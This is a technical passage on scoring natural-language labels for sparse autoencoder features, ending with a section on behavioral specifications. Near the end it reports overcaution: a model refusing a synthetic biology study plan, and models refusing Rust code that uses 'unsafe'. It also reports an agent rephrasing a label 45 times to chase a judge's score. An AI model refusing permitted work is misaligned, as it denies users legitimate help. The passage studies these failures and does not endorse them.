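EleutherAI's detection test covers more of a feature's activity than simulation does. It draws its 50 active texts equally from ten bands of activation strength, so misses on weaker activations also count. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of inactive texts the judge correctly rejects.

Researchers had been writing labels from only a feature's strongest activations. Using this broader sample, EleutherAI found that such labels were too narrow and did worse than labels based on the whole range. A test on the strongest activations alone would have hidden this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that stratified sampling, which takes a set number of examples from each band, can cause the opposite error and produce labels that are too broad. It also attributes most of the variance in label scores to choices about the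 testing procedure.

Detection tests for false positives on only 20 random inactive texts. These can show that a label like "any text at all" is too broad, but they will rarely contain a near miss such as "bus stop".

Fuzzing tests whether a label fits the right part of a text. In EleutherAI's original design, a judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides which texts are marked correctly. For each band of activation strength, five texts have marks on the tokens where the feature is active and two have marks on random other tokens, for a total of 70 texts across all bands. One feature is active on idioms like "over the moon". The label "cheerful storytelling" might pass detection, because many of the active texts are cheerful stories, but it gives a judge no reason to prefer marks on the idiom to marks on other words.

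The feature is active on all 70 texts. Fuzzing can therefore reveal that a label fits the wrong words in those texts, but not that it fits texts where the feature is inactive. The label "the word 'stop'" would score very well, because the judge would accept the marks on "stop" and reject the marks on other words.

Fuzzing may not catch even the errors it was designed for. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing mostly agreed on active texts, but the judge failed badly on texts with the wrong marks. They suspect the task was too hard for the model. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. This supports the two methods if simulation is a good standard, but all three may agree partly because they overlook the same false positives.

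*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the methods at scale and concluded from scores like these that SAE features are much more interpretable than neurons. The labels for SAE features may well be better, but tests that rarely include near misses give stronger evidence of better recall than of better precision.

### Balanced tests and rare features

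Tests with similar numbers of active and inactive texts also give misleading estimates of precision. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and a label correctly picks 90% of those texts and wrongly picks 5% of the others.

| Test set | Active texts | Correct picks | Inactive texts | Wrong picks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 90 | 100 | 5 | 94.7% |
| Ordinary text | 100 | 90 | 99,900 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

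The label and the judge are the same in both rows. Only the number of inactive texts has changed. If *R* is recall, *F* is the share of inactive texts that the label wrongly picks, and *γ* is the base rate, then

precision = *Rγ* / (*Rγ* + *F*(1 − *γ*))

With this formula, *R* and *F* from a balanced test can be used to calculate precision at another base rate, but *F* is hard to measure accurately enough. For a precision of even 50% in this example, *F* must be no higher than 0.09%. A test with 50 random inactive texts can't establish that, because even if the judge correctly rejects all 50, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. To show that *F* is below 0.09%, the judge would have to correctly reject all of about 3,300 random inactive texts.

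EleutherAI ran into this problem when they tried to replace an SAE's encoder with written labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a short text and a feature's label, and had it predict whether the feature was active at the end of the text. With labels based on the whole range of activation, the model found 42% of the active features and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones.

The SAE has about 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. With 42% recall, the model correctly picks about 21 of the active features, but with a 10% error rate on the inactive ones, it also wrongly picks about 13,000, so precision is below 0.2%. The cases here are different features on one text, rather than different texts for one feature, but the arithmetic is the same. EleutherAI estimate that the model would have to reject 99.9% to 99.99% of inactive features correctly, which would reduce the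 wrong picks to between 13 and 130.

The reported F1 is 0.24 because the test used all the active features but only 1,000 of the inactive ones. With the same error rates and all 131,000 features, F1 would be about 0.003. The smaller test is still useful for comparing labels with each other, but it doesn't show whether the labels can replace the encoder.

### Texts written from the label

Random texts contain few false positives, so searching among texts that fit the label is more efficient. Generation scoring does this by having a language model write new ones. The score is the share of those texts that activate the feature.

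In an early trial with 300 labels for GPT-2 features, EleutherAI had a model write ten texts per label. For many labels, none of the texts activated the feature. Some of these labels probably left out necessary context, but the model may also have written poor texts.

*SAEExplainer* gives an example from Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for many SAEs, describes one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model given this label wrote a sentence about putting a button inside an HTML template, and the feature's activation was zero. A more specific label named the Dart programming language, one of its libraries and some related terms. A sentence written from that label activated the feature at 135.5, well above its highest recorded value of 80.6.

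*SAEExplainer* found similar failures across three models. It tested labels on two layers in each model, with 300 features per layer and ten sentences per label. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest recorded value. With Neuronpedia's default labels, only 16% to 38% of sentences succeeded, depending on the model and layer. The range was 19% to 56% with labels by the stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

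The cutoff is strict, so a sentence that activates the feature weakly counts as a failure. But many default labels also failed a much easier test. For each label, a model wrote five sentences to fit the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. Between 38% and 70% of the default labels passed.

Generation says almost nothing about misses. In *SAEExplainer*, a model learned to write labels that led to strong activations, and one of its labels changed during training:

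| Stage of training | Label | Sentences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Start | naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
| After one round | shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates | 80% |
| After two rounds | shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly of Royal Navy ships, including cancellation and fate | 100% |

The final label may be exactly right, but if the feature is also active on French or Japanese ships, this test won't detect that, because the final label doesn't prompt a model to write about them. Rewarding labels for this score alone can therefore favor ones that are too narrow.

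*SAEExplainer* reports some evidence of that. When the researchers increased the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten, the generation score rose, but the labels became less useful for recognizing text that the model wrote with the feature artificially amplified. They attribute the decline to a preference for strongly activating labels, which narrowed what the labels covered. They didn't measure recall directly, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

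Generation can also miss false positives if the test sentences are too similar. A model given the label "the word 'stop'" might write ten sentences that all contain "don't stop". If the feature responds only to "don't stop", all ten would activate it, and the label would seem to have perfect precision.

### Hard negatives from similar features

Another way to find false positives is to test on hard negatives, which are inactive texts that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI looked for them using the SAE's own features. Features with similar directions in the model's activity often respond to related things, so a text that activates a similar feature but not the one being described is likely to be a hard negative. For the "stop" feature, a text about a bus stop would be a good candidate.

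EleutherAI treated its results as preliminary because the method didn't properly account for features that are often active together. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead searched for sentences that don't activate a feature but are similar to ones that do. They report that these sentences expose faulty labels more effectively and that existing labels tend to be too broad.

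Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the same labels with both kinds of negatives. They took 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight models. One language model wrote the labels. For each feature, another judged up to 50 active texts, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 inactive texts on which a similar feature was active. The table gives the average AUC for five of the models. AUC is the chance that an active text fits the label better than an inactive one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

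| Model | Labels by Qwen: random negatives | Labels by Qwen: hard negatives | Labels by Mistral: random negatives | Labels by Mistral: hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

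The scores fell for all eight models with both sets of labels, by an average of 0.12 for Qwen's and 0.08 for Mistral's. Since only the inactive texts changed, misses can't explain the drop. Some of it may come from errors by the judge, because near misses are harder to judge even with a perfect label.

The choice of negatives also changed the comparison between models. The labels for Gemma-2-9B seemed clearly better than those for the much older GPT-2 when tested with random negatives, but about equally good with hard negatives. A researcher who used only random negatives might conclude that the newer model's features are easier to describe, when its labels may only be better at ruling out unrelated text.

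Researchers can also search for counterexamples one feature at a time, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* did for features that seemed to represent reasoning. It describes altered versions of strongly activating reasoning texts that suppress the feature. These versions are false positives of the label "reasoning". The study concludes that, in the settings it examined, SAEs can favor simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning.

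The four tests can rank two labels in opposite orders. Suppose a perfect judge applies the tests to the 1,000 texts with the "stop" feature, the generated texts resemble the texts that match the label, and the hard negatives are the 25 inactive texts that contain "stop".

| Test | Score | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | balanced accuracy | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing | balanced accuracy | 100% | 83% |
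| Generation | share of texts that activate the feature | 37.5% | 100% |
| Active texts and hard negatives | balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |

Detection and fuzzing score the broad label higher, although its F1 on the full set is 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the narrow one. Generation scores the narrow label higher, but the score is perfect and so doesn't reflect the cases that label misses. Only the test with hard negatives shows the faults of both labels.

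The hard-negative score still doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text, because the researcher decides how many near misses to include. With 15 active texts and 15 hard negatives, the label "the word 'stop'" would have a precision of 50%, compared with 37.5% on the full set. If near misses were much rarer in ordinary text, the test would understate precision instead. Estimating precision in use requires a random sample of the ordinary texts that the label picks out. Collecting one is easy when a keyword search can find those texts, but takes much more work when a judge has to read everything.

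### Answers hidden in the layout

All of these tests assume that a judge needs the label to answer correctly, but Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that judges often don't. The main example is a set of 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features from GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 excerpts on which the feature is active and five on which it is inactive. Every excerpt has some marked tokens, and a language model judges whether they fit the label.

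The active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. The marks in active excerpts therefore nearly always include the middle token, while those in inactive excerpts almost never do. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had both.

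The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks in inactive excerpts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. But a second rule, which scored 0.969, uses only the number of marks, which averages 3.6 in inactive excerpts and 1.9 in active ones.

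Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's simulation data. For each neuron, the files list the five top-activating texts before the random ones. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts, and none elsewhere, averaged a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels.

A formula shows why such a crude rule can work. The correlation in a simulation test has one part from differences within texts and another from differences between texts:

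*r* = *r*_w √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*_b *ηη̂*

Here *r*_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and *r*_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. *η*² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions. If a simulator predicts the same value for every token in a text, the first part is zero, and the score can be as high as *η*. In OpenAI's data, *η* averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

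A label that is much too broad can still score well. If all five top texts are about baseball but the neuron is active only on players' surnames, the label "baseball" is enough to tell the top texts from the random ones. Reporting *r*_w separately would show whether the label also helps find the right tokens.

None of this proves that the language models exploited the layout. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's texts. In Neuronpedia's data, only 16 excerpts per judge could be used to test whether the judge relied on the middle token, and there was no sign that it did. Chen also had a commercial model, Jev, simulate 49 features on the stored excerpts and on new excerpts cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the features ranked fairly similarly on both (rank correlation 0.73). The two sets of excerpts also differed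 in length and in their share of inactive text, so the layout may explain only some of the fall. The published scores are therefore doubtful as absolute figures, but there is only weak evidence against the published rankings.

There is stronger evidence that a model can learn the layout if it trains on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts with labels, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

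Chen also found that in the current version of EleutherAI's software, ten of the 50 test examples for each feature had already been shown to the model that wrote the label. If those ten are active texts, measured recall is probably too high, since a label should fit the examples it was based on.

Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random positions, giving active and inactive excerpts the same pattern of marks, and reporting the best score that a rule can reach without the label. Swapping labels between features is another useful check. On the new excerpts, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when it received the wrong labels, so it was using the labels. But removing clues from the layout doesn't add near misses. Chen's new test set has five active and five random excerpts per feature, so a label as broad as "the word 'stop'" could still do well.

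## Telling a bad label from a bad feature

Precision and recall compare a label with a feature, so a fault in either the label or the feature can lower the scores. Low precision may mean that the label is too broad, or that the feature is inactive on some texts that belong to its apparent concept. Low recall may mean that the label is too narrow, or that the feature responds to several unrelated things or responds weakly to almost anything.

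| Low score | Possible fault in the label | Possible fault in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | too broad | gaps |
| Recall | too narrow | several meanings, or noisy weak activations |

It makes sense to call a feature bad when no short label could have both high precision and high recall. In a sense the label is always at fault, because a label should describe the feature as it is, and a label that listed every exception would be perfect for any feature. But nobody can use a label with hundreds of exceptions. The distinction matters because rewriting a label is easy, while replacing a feature usually means training a new SAE.

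### Features with gaps

When a language model writes texts from a label and they fail to activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may not activate on every example of its concept. Tian and colleagues removed this ambiguity by leaving out the label. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it, which is roughly the precision that a perfect label would have. When they also showed the model an automatically generated label in early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often. The researchers believe some of the labels were too general.

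The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. Most features were much more sensitive, but a high interpretability score doesn't rule out low sensitivity.

Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor texts. Human raters checked this by comparing texts with a feature's activating excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The feature may still follow a subtle rule that neither the raters nor the model noticed, but then a label written by people like these raters would also be too broad.

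Testing a feature both with and without its label helps show which of the two is at fault. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", texts written from the label "the word 'stop'" would often fail to activate it, but nearly all texts modeled on its activating excerpts would succeed, so the fault is in the label. If both kinds of text often fail, the feature probably misses some cases of its concept.

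Gaps seem to be more common in SAEs with more features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The trend also appeared in seven other types of SAE, and in the main set it remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features are active. However, they tested only features that were active fairly often and stayed active on shortened excerpts. This excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest ones, so the averages may not hold for rare features or those that depend on long contexts.

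### Why absorption creates gaps

Feature absorption is one known cause of gaps. The S feature described by Chanin and colleagues has a gap at "short". SAE training rewards having few active features, and "short" has its own feature and always begins with S, so the S feature need not activate too.

Suppose that a model's activity on "short" is the sum of a direction *d*_S for the first letter and a direction *d*_short for the rest of the word. An SAE could represent this with two active features:

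*x* ≈ *b* + 1 × *d*_S + 1 × *d*_short

It could also add the first-letter direction to the feature for "short" and leave the S feature inactive:

*x* ≈ *b* + 1 × (*d*_S + *d*_short)

Both versions reconstruct the activity equally well, but total activation falls from 2 to 1. (If every direction must have length 1 and the two are at right angles, the total falls only to about 1.4.) The version with the gap therefore gets a lower training penalty. The same can happen with math and algebra.

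Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of cases, occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept became inactive whenever the rarer one was present, which was a fifth of the cases where it should have been active. A label naming the common concept would therefore have perfect recall but only 80% precision. No relabeling experiment could reveal a simpler rule, because the feature itself leaves out part of the concept.

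In Gemma 2 2B, the "short" feature points about a fifth as much in the first-letter direction as the S feature does. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the first-letter part of its direction. The model therefore represents the first letter of "short" normally, and the gap comes from the SAE.

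Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, which fits the decline in sensitivity. Changing how many features are active doesn't solve the problem. SAEs with few active features tended to learn first-letter features that missed many words but were rarely active on others, so a label like "starts with S" was too broad, with high recall and low precision. SAEs with many active features tended to show the reverse, so the same label was too narrow, with low recall and high precision.

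A more specific label can fix some gaps. One SAE has separate features for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". The label "starts with L" is too broad for either, but adding the case makes it accurate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar pair of features that push the model's output in nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. One is active around "the" and the other around possessives such as "whose". Each context is easy to name, so the labels can include it.

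Gaps like the one at "short" are harder to describe and easy to overlook. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has a separate feature. Each feature's label looked accurate on its own. An expert noticed the problem only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

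### Weak activations and several meanings

Low recall often comes from the label. For example, EleutherAI found that labels based on a feature's strongest activations were too narrow. It compared labels based on the top 10, 20 or 40 examples with labels based on the same number of examples from the whole range of activation. It also tried random selections from the top 200 examples, and a mixture of those and examples from the whole range. Labels from the whole range worked better on weaker activations. The features were the same in each case, so the labels must have caused that part of the shortfall.

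A wider sample doesn't help if the weak activations have no clear pattern. Judges did worse on weak activations with either kind of label, and EleutherAI suggests that these are less related to the feature's concept, especially in smaller SAEs. If so, leaving them out of the label lowers recall, while trying to cover them can make the label so vague that it loses precision. One alternative is to raise the cutoff for what counts as active and say so in the label, as in "strongly active on the Golden Gate Bridge".

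A feature with several meanings can lower recall even if all its activations are strong. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If each accounts for half of the active texts, the label "Socrates" has perfect precision and 50% recall. The label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would raise recall to 100%, and Puri and colleagues explicitly accept such labels as long as they cover everything the feature encodes. But the feature is still poorly suited to monitoring or changing a single concept, and listing its meanings becomes impractical if there are twenty.

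Zhang and Wang also found that the features that matter most to an SAE's output may be the hardest to label. They tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs by giving a judge each feature's label and asking it to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. The judge ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right one time in six. This small difference could come from poor labels or from features with several meanings. But in a separate experiment on artificial data with known concepts, which needed no labels or judge, the dominant features were less likely to respond to only one concept.

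### When expert labels score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to sort label failures by cause. They examined the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels failed:

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a label that listed specific tokens but missed a paragraph-break pattern |
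| Described the input although the feature mainly affects the output | 7 | a feature that makes words about applications more likely |
| Wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

They then compared three sets of labels for 27 features. Delphi wrote one set in a single step, an AI agent wrote another after running experiments on the features, and interpretability researchers wrote the third. These researchers tested their own prompts, artificially amplified features, and tried to cover edge cases and weaker activations. The table shows average scores, including those for detection, in which a judge uses the label to recognize texts that activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which the judge uses it to recognize correctly marked tokens.

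| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the expert labels are more accurate, but that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplies them because of their qualifications. One of their examples strongly supports this. Delphi labeled a feature "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so with a perfect judge the expert label couldn't have lower recall. It could have lower precision only if inactive texts in the test contained "thus far" or "to date", which should be rare. The judge almost certainly misapplied the expert label, perhaps because the label listed the individual words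 "so", "thus" and "to" before the phrases.

The embedding scores support the same conclusion. As Kim and colleagues explain, this method uses no judge and only measures whether a label is closer in meaning to active texts than to inactive ones. The expert labels scored almost as well as the others, so they probably had the right topic, but the score is too coarse to show whether their qualifications were correct.

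But some expert labels may be hard to apply. One label, for grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, did well in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection, worse than guessing. People can easily disagree about what counts as nonstandard, and the label's author has an advantage in a manual test because they know which cases they had in mind. If another reader can't use a label to pick the right texts, its precision and recall are low for that reader, however well the author understands the feature.

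Both explanations are probably right for some features. The scores show that the expert labels were a poor choice for this particular judge, but not that the experts understood the features less well. To separate the two explanations, one could have people who didn't write the expert labels use them to sort the same texts. If they did well, the problem would be the judge, and if they also did badly, it would be the wording.

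Parkhamchuk and Payne also consider the results weak evidence that the SAE's features, rather than the labels, limit the scores. The low expert scores don't support this, since Delphi's labels for the same features scored 85%. A more relevant result is that the best labels averaged 91.6% for the five features whose activation was most concentrated on a single token, but only 76.7% for the five with the most spread-out activation. All three methods did worse on the spread-out features, which suggests that these are harder to describe in a sentence or two, but five features per group is very few.

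Better labels might still be possible even though the agent failed to beat Delphi. In one case it spent 45 attempts rephrasing a label to gain 2% without investigating the feature further, and its labels came to resemble Delphi's because the judge rewarded that style. It did correct some errors, such as a label about the word "on" for a feature that responds to nouns related to television. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that its agent improved on labels written in one step. That system tests competing hypotheses with targeted prompts and uses several metrics, so it may be less likely to optimize for a single score.

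### Labels that mean different things to different readers

Precision and recall assume that a label picks out a definite set of texts, but many labels don't. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Suppose that a feature is active on 2000, 2001 and 2002 but not on 2003, and that a test contains each year equally often. The label's precision and recall then both depend on whether the range includes its endpoints.

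| Reading | Picks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End years included | 2000, 2001, 2002, 2003 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |
| End years excluded | 2001, 2002 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% |

The label is too broad on one reading and too narrow on the other, so two careful judges could recommend opposite corrections even with the same feature and test.

Huang and colleagues chose to include the end years, but found other vague labels harder to interpret. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If this includes question marks, a feature that is active only on periods lowers the label's precision. If it means only periods, the first half of the label adds nothing. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's set of neuron descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in a label about pizza and related food items. The related items could be Italian food, pizza toppings or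 both.

Removing ambiguous sentences from the tests was a sensible way to measure clear errors. But in practice readers have to decide ambiguous cases too, and precision and recall measured this way don't reflect how often they would be unsure what a label covers.

One solution is to write labels in a formal language, such as the one Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed in *Semantic Regexes*. Its labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people understand features. Since accuracy didn't rise much, vague wording is probably not the main reason for low scores. But it does make low scores harder to interpret, and a simple rule such as "2000 to 2003, including both" removes that problem without a formal language.

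### Separating the causes with several scores

*FADE*, by Puri and colleagues, uses four scores to show how a label and a feature fail to match. A language model does the writing and rating.

| Score | How it works | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | compares activations on texts written from the label with activations on random texts | the label is wrong or too broad, or the feature has gaps |
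| Responsiveness | rates natural texts with strong and weak activations for the concept, and checks whether those with the concept activate the feature more | the concept is a poor guide to the feature's activity |
| Purity | uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations occur only with the concept | the label is too narrow, or the feature has several meanings |
| Faithfulness | changes the feature's activation while the model writes, and checks whether the concept appears more often | the feature has little effect on how often the concept appears |

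Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, with AUC calculated from the feature's activations. Zero means the activations don't separate the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

The pattern of scores helps distinguish a bad label from a bad feature. The label "belt", for the "under someone's belt" feature, has high responsiveness and purity but low clarity. Another feature's label captures the main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds strongly to other things. A third feature responds to "each" and to many unrelated words, and both clarity and purity are low.

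The scores alone still can't show the cause. A label like "'stop' after 'don't'" would also have high clarity and imperfect purity, although the feature has one simple meaning. Someone has to read the strong activations that the label misses and see whether a slightly wider label would cover them.

Comparing different labels for the same features gives stronger evidence. Puri and colleagues did this with two SAEs of different sizes:

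| SAE | Labels | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 features | by Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 features | by Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Better labels raised both scores, so Neuronpedia's labels caused at least part of the shortfall. Clarity was lower in the larger SAE with either set of labels. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes precise labels harder to write. Gaps may also contribute, since Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, even when it is measured without labels.

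Kim and colleagues tried to count the causes across all 16,384 features of one SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B. Three experts each categorized 85 to 106 features by hand, using examples, labels by three language models and their scores. A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to the remaining features. According to these results, 45% to 51% of features had good labels, 43% to 46% were active on texts with no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% had a real pattern that the labels missed.

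The exact shares are unreliable because the classifier often disagreed with a reference set that one of the researchers prepared with help from a language model. The judgments made by hand agreed better with that set, and in them bad features also outnumbered bad labels. The three experts found 16, 20 and 25 features without a coherent pattern, but only 5, 9 and 6 with a pattern that the label had missed. However, the system chose which features they saw, and it had no separate category for features with several meanings or features best described by their output, so some of those may have been counted as noise.

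Label scores alone did much worse at finding noisy features. A crude rule based on fixed score cutoffs classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as having good labels. A label can therefore score well enough to pass even when an expert sees no clear pattern in the feature's activity.

### Features best described by their output

Some features are hard to describe by the texts that activate them but easy by what they make the model write next. EleutherAI found one such feature in Pythia, a small model. It activates on a seemingly random mix of function words and punctuation, and makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A good label would be "promotes gendered pronouns".

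Precision and recall can't properly evaluate such a label, because both depend on which texts activate the feature and the label doesn't describe those texts. To use it in a detection test, a judge would have to work out from each text whether the model is about to favor a gendered pronoun. A label about function words might score better on both measures without explaining what the feature does. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, an expert label for a feature that anticipates words related to applications scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. They estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind.

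Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to write labels from a feature's output in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One calculates directly which words the feature's direction favors. The other amplifies the feature on sample texts and records which words become more likely. To test a label, they amplified its feature while the model wrote, and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

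For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating texts passed this test about 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for the two kinds of output-based labels. Labels based on activating texts generally did better when the test was whether sentences written from a label activate the feature. Labels based on both kinds of information usually did best on both tests. Puri and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Output-based labels had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for Puri and colleagues' own labels) but lower clarity (0.38, against 0.57).

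Input- and output-based descriptions often complement each other. One feature is active mainly in text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Neither fact explains the feature alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had both passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that fit together, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 had no clear connection between the labels. A label can therefore be accurate about a feature's input and still leave out much of what the feature does.

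Testing the output also helps with "dead" features, which no text in a dataset activates. Recall is undefined for such features because there are no active texts to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the words and labels from their output-based methods for 1,850 apparently dead features. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one type of SAE and 9% in another, so these features had seemed dead only because the dataset lacked text that activated them. In most of these cases, a beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough.

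## Behavioral specifications: covering the cases and judging them correctly

Feature labels describe small parts of a model, but people also describe the behavior of whole models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how the companies want their models to act. A test report might instead describe how a model does act, such as by giving shorter answers than the previous version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target usually up to three months ahead of what OpenAI's models do, so its wording should be judged by what the author wanted, not by what the models do.

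### Two errors in one rule

In 2025, the Model Spec's rule about imminent harm told the assistant to avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm" and to offer a disclaimer and generic, commonly known advice instead. The table applies this rule to four invented answers. The picks are the answers the rule's wording forbids, and the real instances are the answers its author would want to forbid.

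| Answer | Would the author forbid it? | Does the wording forbid it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells someone to pull a knife out of a wound | yes | yes | true positive |
| Gives CPR steps to someone whose father has collapsed | no | yes | false positive |
| Tells someone who took far too much acetaminophen to sleep it off | yes | no, because the liver damage takes days | false negative |
| Tells someone to call an ambulance | no | no | true negative |

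The rule is too broad because it forbids the CPR instructions, and too narrow because the word "immediate" leaves out slow poisoning. Another rule may well forbid the acetaminophen answer, so the document may still cover a case that this one misses. To undo the false positive on the CPR instructions, the document would need an exception or a rule with more authority.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran into the CPR problem when they tested models in *SpecEval*. Most models scored poorly on this rule, and the judges' explanations showed that judges had failed answers for explaining how to perform CPR. The researchers blame both the rule's wording and judges that applied it too literally.

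Over-refusal is when a model declines requests it should answer. A rule that is too broad can cause it, but so can a model or filter that misapplies a sound rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* a request for a synthetic biology study plan that Claude 4 Opus refused. They attribute the refusal to an overcautious filter for biological risks, so rewording a general specification would probably not have helped. Some larger models also refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, even though "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature there.

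Tests of over-refusal need both harmless and harmful requests, because on harmless requests alone a model with good judgment would look no better than one that never refuses. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses 500 harmless requests and a set of harmful ones. It treats the model as the classifier, so refusing harmful requests raises recall and refusing harmless ones lowers precision. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly on biology prompts, and adds 15 requests that any model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

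### Specifications that run as code

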